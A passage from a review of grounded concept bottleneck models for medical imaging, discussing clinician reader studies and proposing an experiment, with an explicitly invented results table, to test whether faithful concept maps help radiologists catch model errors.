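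The benefit of localised explanations in chest X-rays may not carry over to breast ultrasound. On a chest X-ray, a map can help a radiologist search by highlighting a small lesion she has missed, or expose a false alarm by highlighting normal tissue. In a breast ultrasound image the lump is usually obvious, so a map that highlights it adds no new information. She needs to know whether the border or something else produced the score for "spiculated margin", and SG-CBM's lesion zone is too coarse to show that.

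The reader study closest to SG-CBM tested a concept bottleneck model for obstetric ultrasound with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, the clinicians found the model's outlines of anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. The review lists understanding and usefulness as the study's measures, but not accuracy, trust or the response to wrong advice.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* also measured attitudes. Ten nuclear medicine radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI and said they would be more willing to adopt it if it had explanations, whether based on concepts or on image features. They also said that explanations helped them to confirm or challenge the AI's advice. This is promising, but their opinions don't measure how many errors they caught.

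### The comparison that would isolate grounding

To find out whether grounding helps clinicians, a study would have to show them the same images, diagnoses and concept scores in three ways: with faithful maps, with plausible but unfaithful maps, and without maps. None of these studies makes that comparison.

A study comparing faithful concept maps with merely plausible ones is hard to set up because the two look the same on many images. If a model correctly scores a spiculated margin from the border of the lump, both maps highlight the lump. The study therefore needs images on which the model used the wrong evidence and the researchers know what that evidence was.

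Researchers could create such images by training a model on scans where spiculated lumps appear with a printed label, then adding the label to scans of smooth lumps. If the spiculation score rises when they add the label and falls when they erase it, the label caused the error. A faithful map would highlight the label, while a plausible one would highlight the lump. Some scans should also have both a label and real spicules, to check whether readers reject a correct finding just because the map looks wrong.

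The following invented results show why accuracy alone would be a poor way to judge the outcome. In this example, there are two possible diagnoses and the model is right on 80% of the images.

| Display | Readers accept correct advice | Readers accept wrong advice | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts without maps | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Concepts with faithful maps | 85% | 40% | 80% |
| Concepts with plausible but unfaithful maps | 90% | 75% | 77% |

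Here the unfaithful maps raise accuracy by five points over no maps, because readers accept more of the model's advice and most of it is correct. But readers also miss more of its errors. If the model became less accurate at a new hospital, the gain would shrink and then reverse. A study that compared each of the last two displays only with the first would find that both kinds of map improve accuracy.

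Each reader should see each lesion only once, with the display chosen at random. This would remove the effects of memory and practice that complicate the studies with a fixed order.

The study would also have to be large. Detecting a rise in agreement with wrong advice from 63% to 68%, as in the first melanoma study, would take roughly 1,500 readings of wrong advice for each display. (This assumes independent readings, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% significance level.) That study had 1,714 readings with explanations, of which only about 330 can have involved wrong advice. Including more images that the model gets wrong would help, but readers might become unusually suspicious if it failed too often.

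Developers of grounded CBMs have yet to run even a simpler test. Fang and colleagues say that GenCBM's maps let users verify its concepts, but they report no experiment with clinicians. Tonmoy and colleagues write that a study with radiologists is still needed to test whether grounding speeds up and strengthens expert review. Comparing how radiologists perform with SG-CBM and with the plain CBM would not show whether the maps help, because the two models also give different concept scores, which could explain any improvement.
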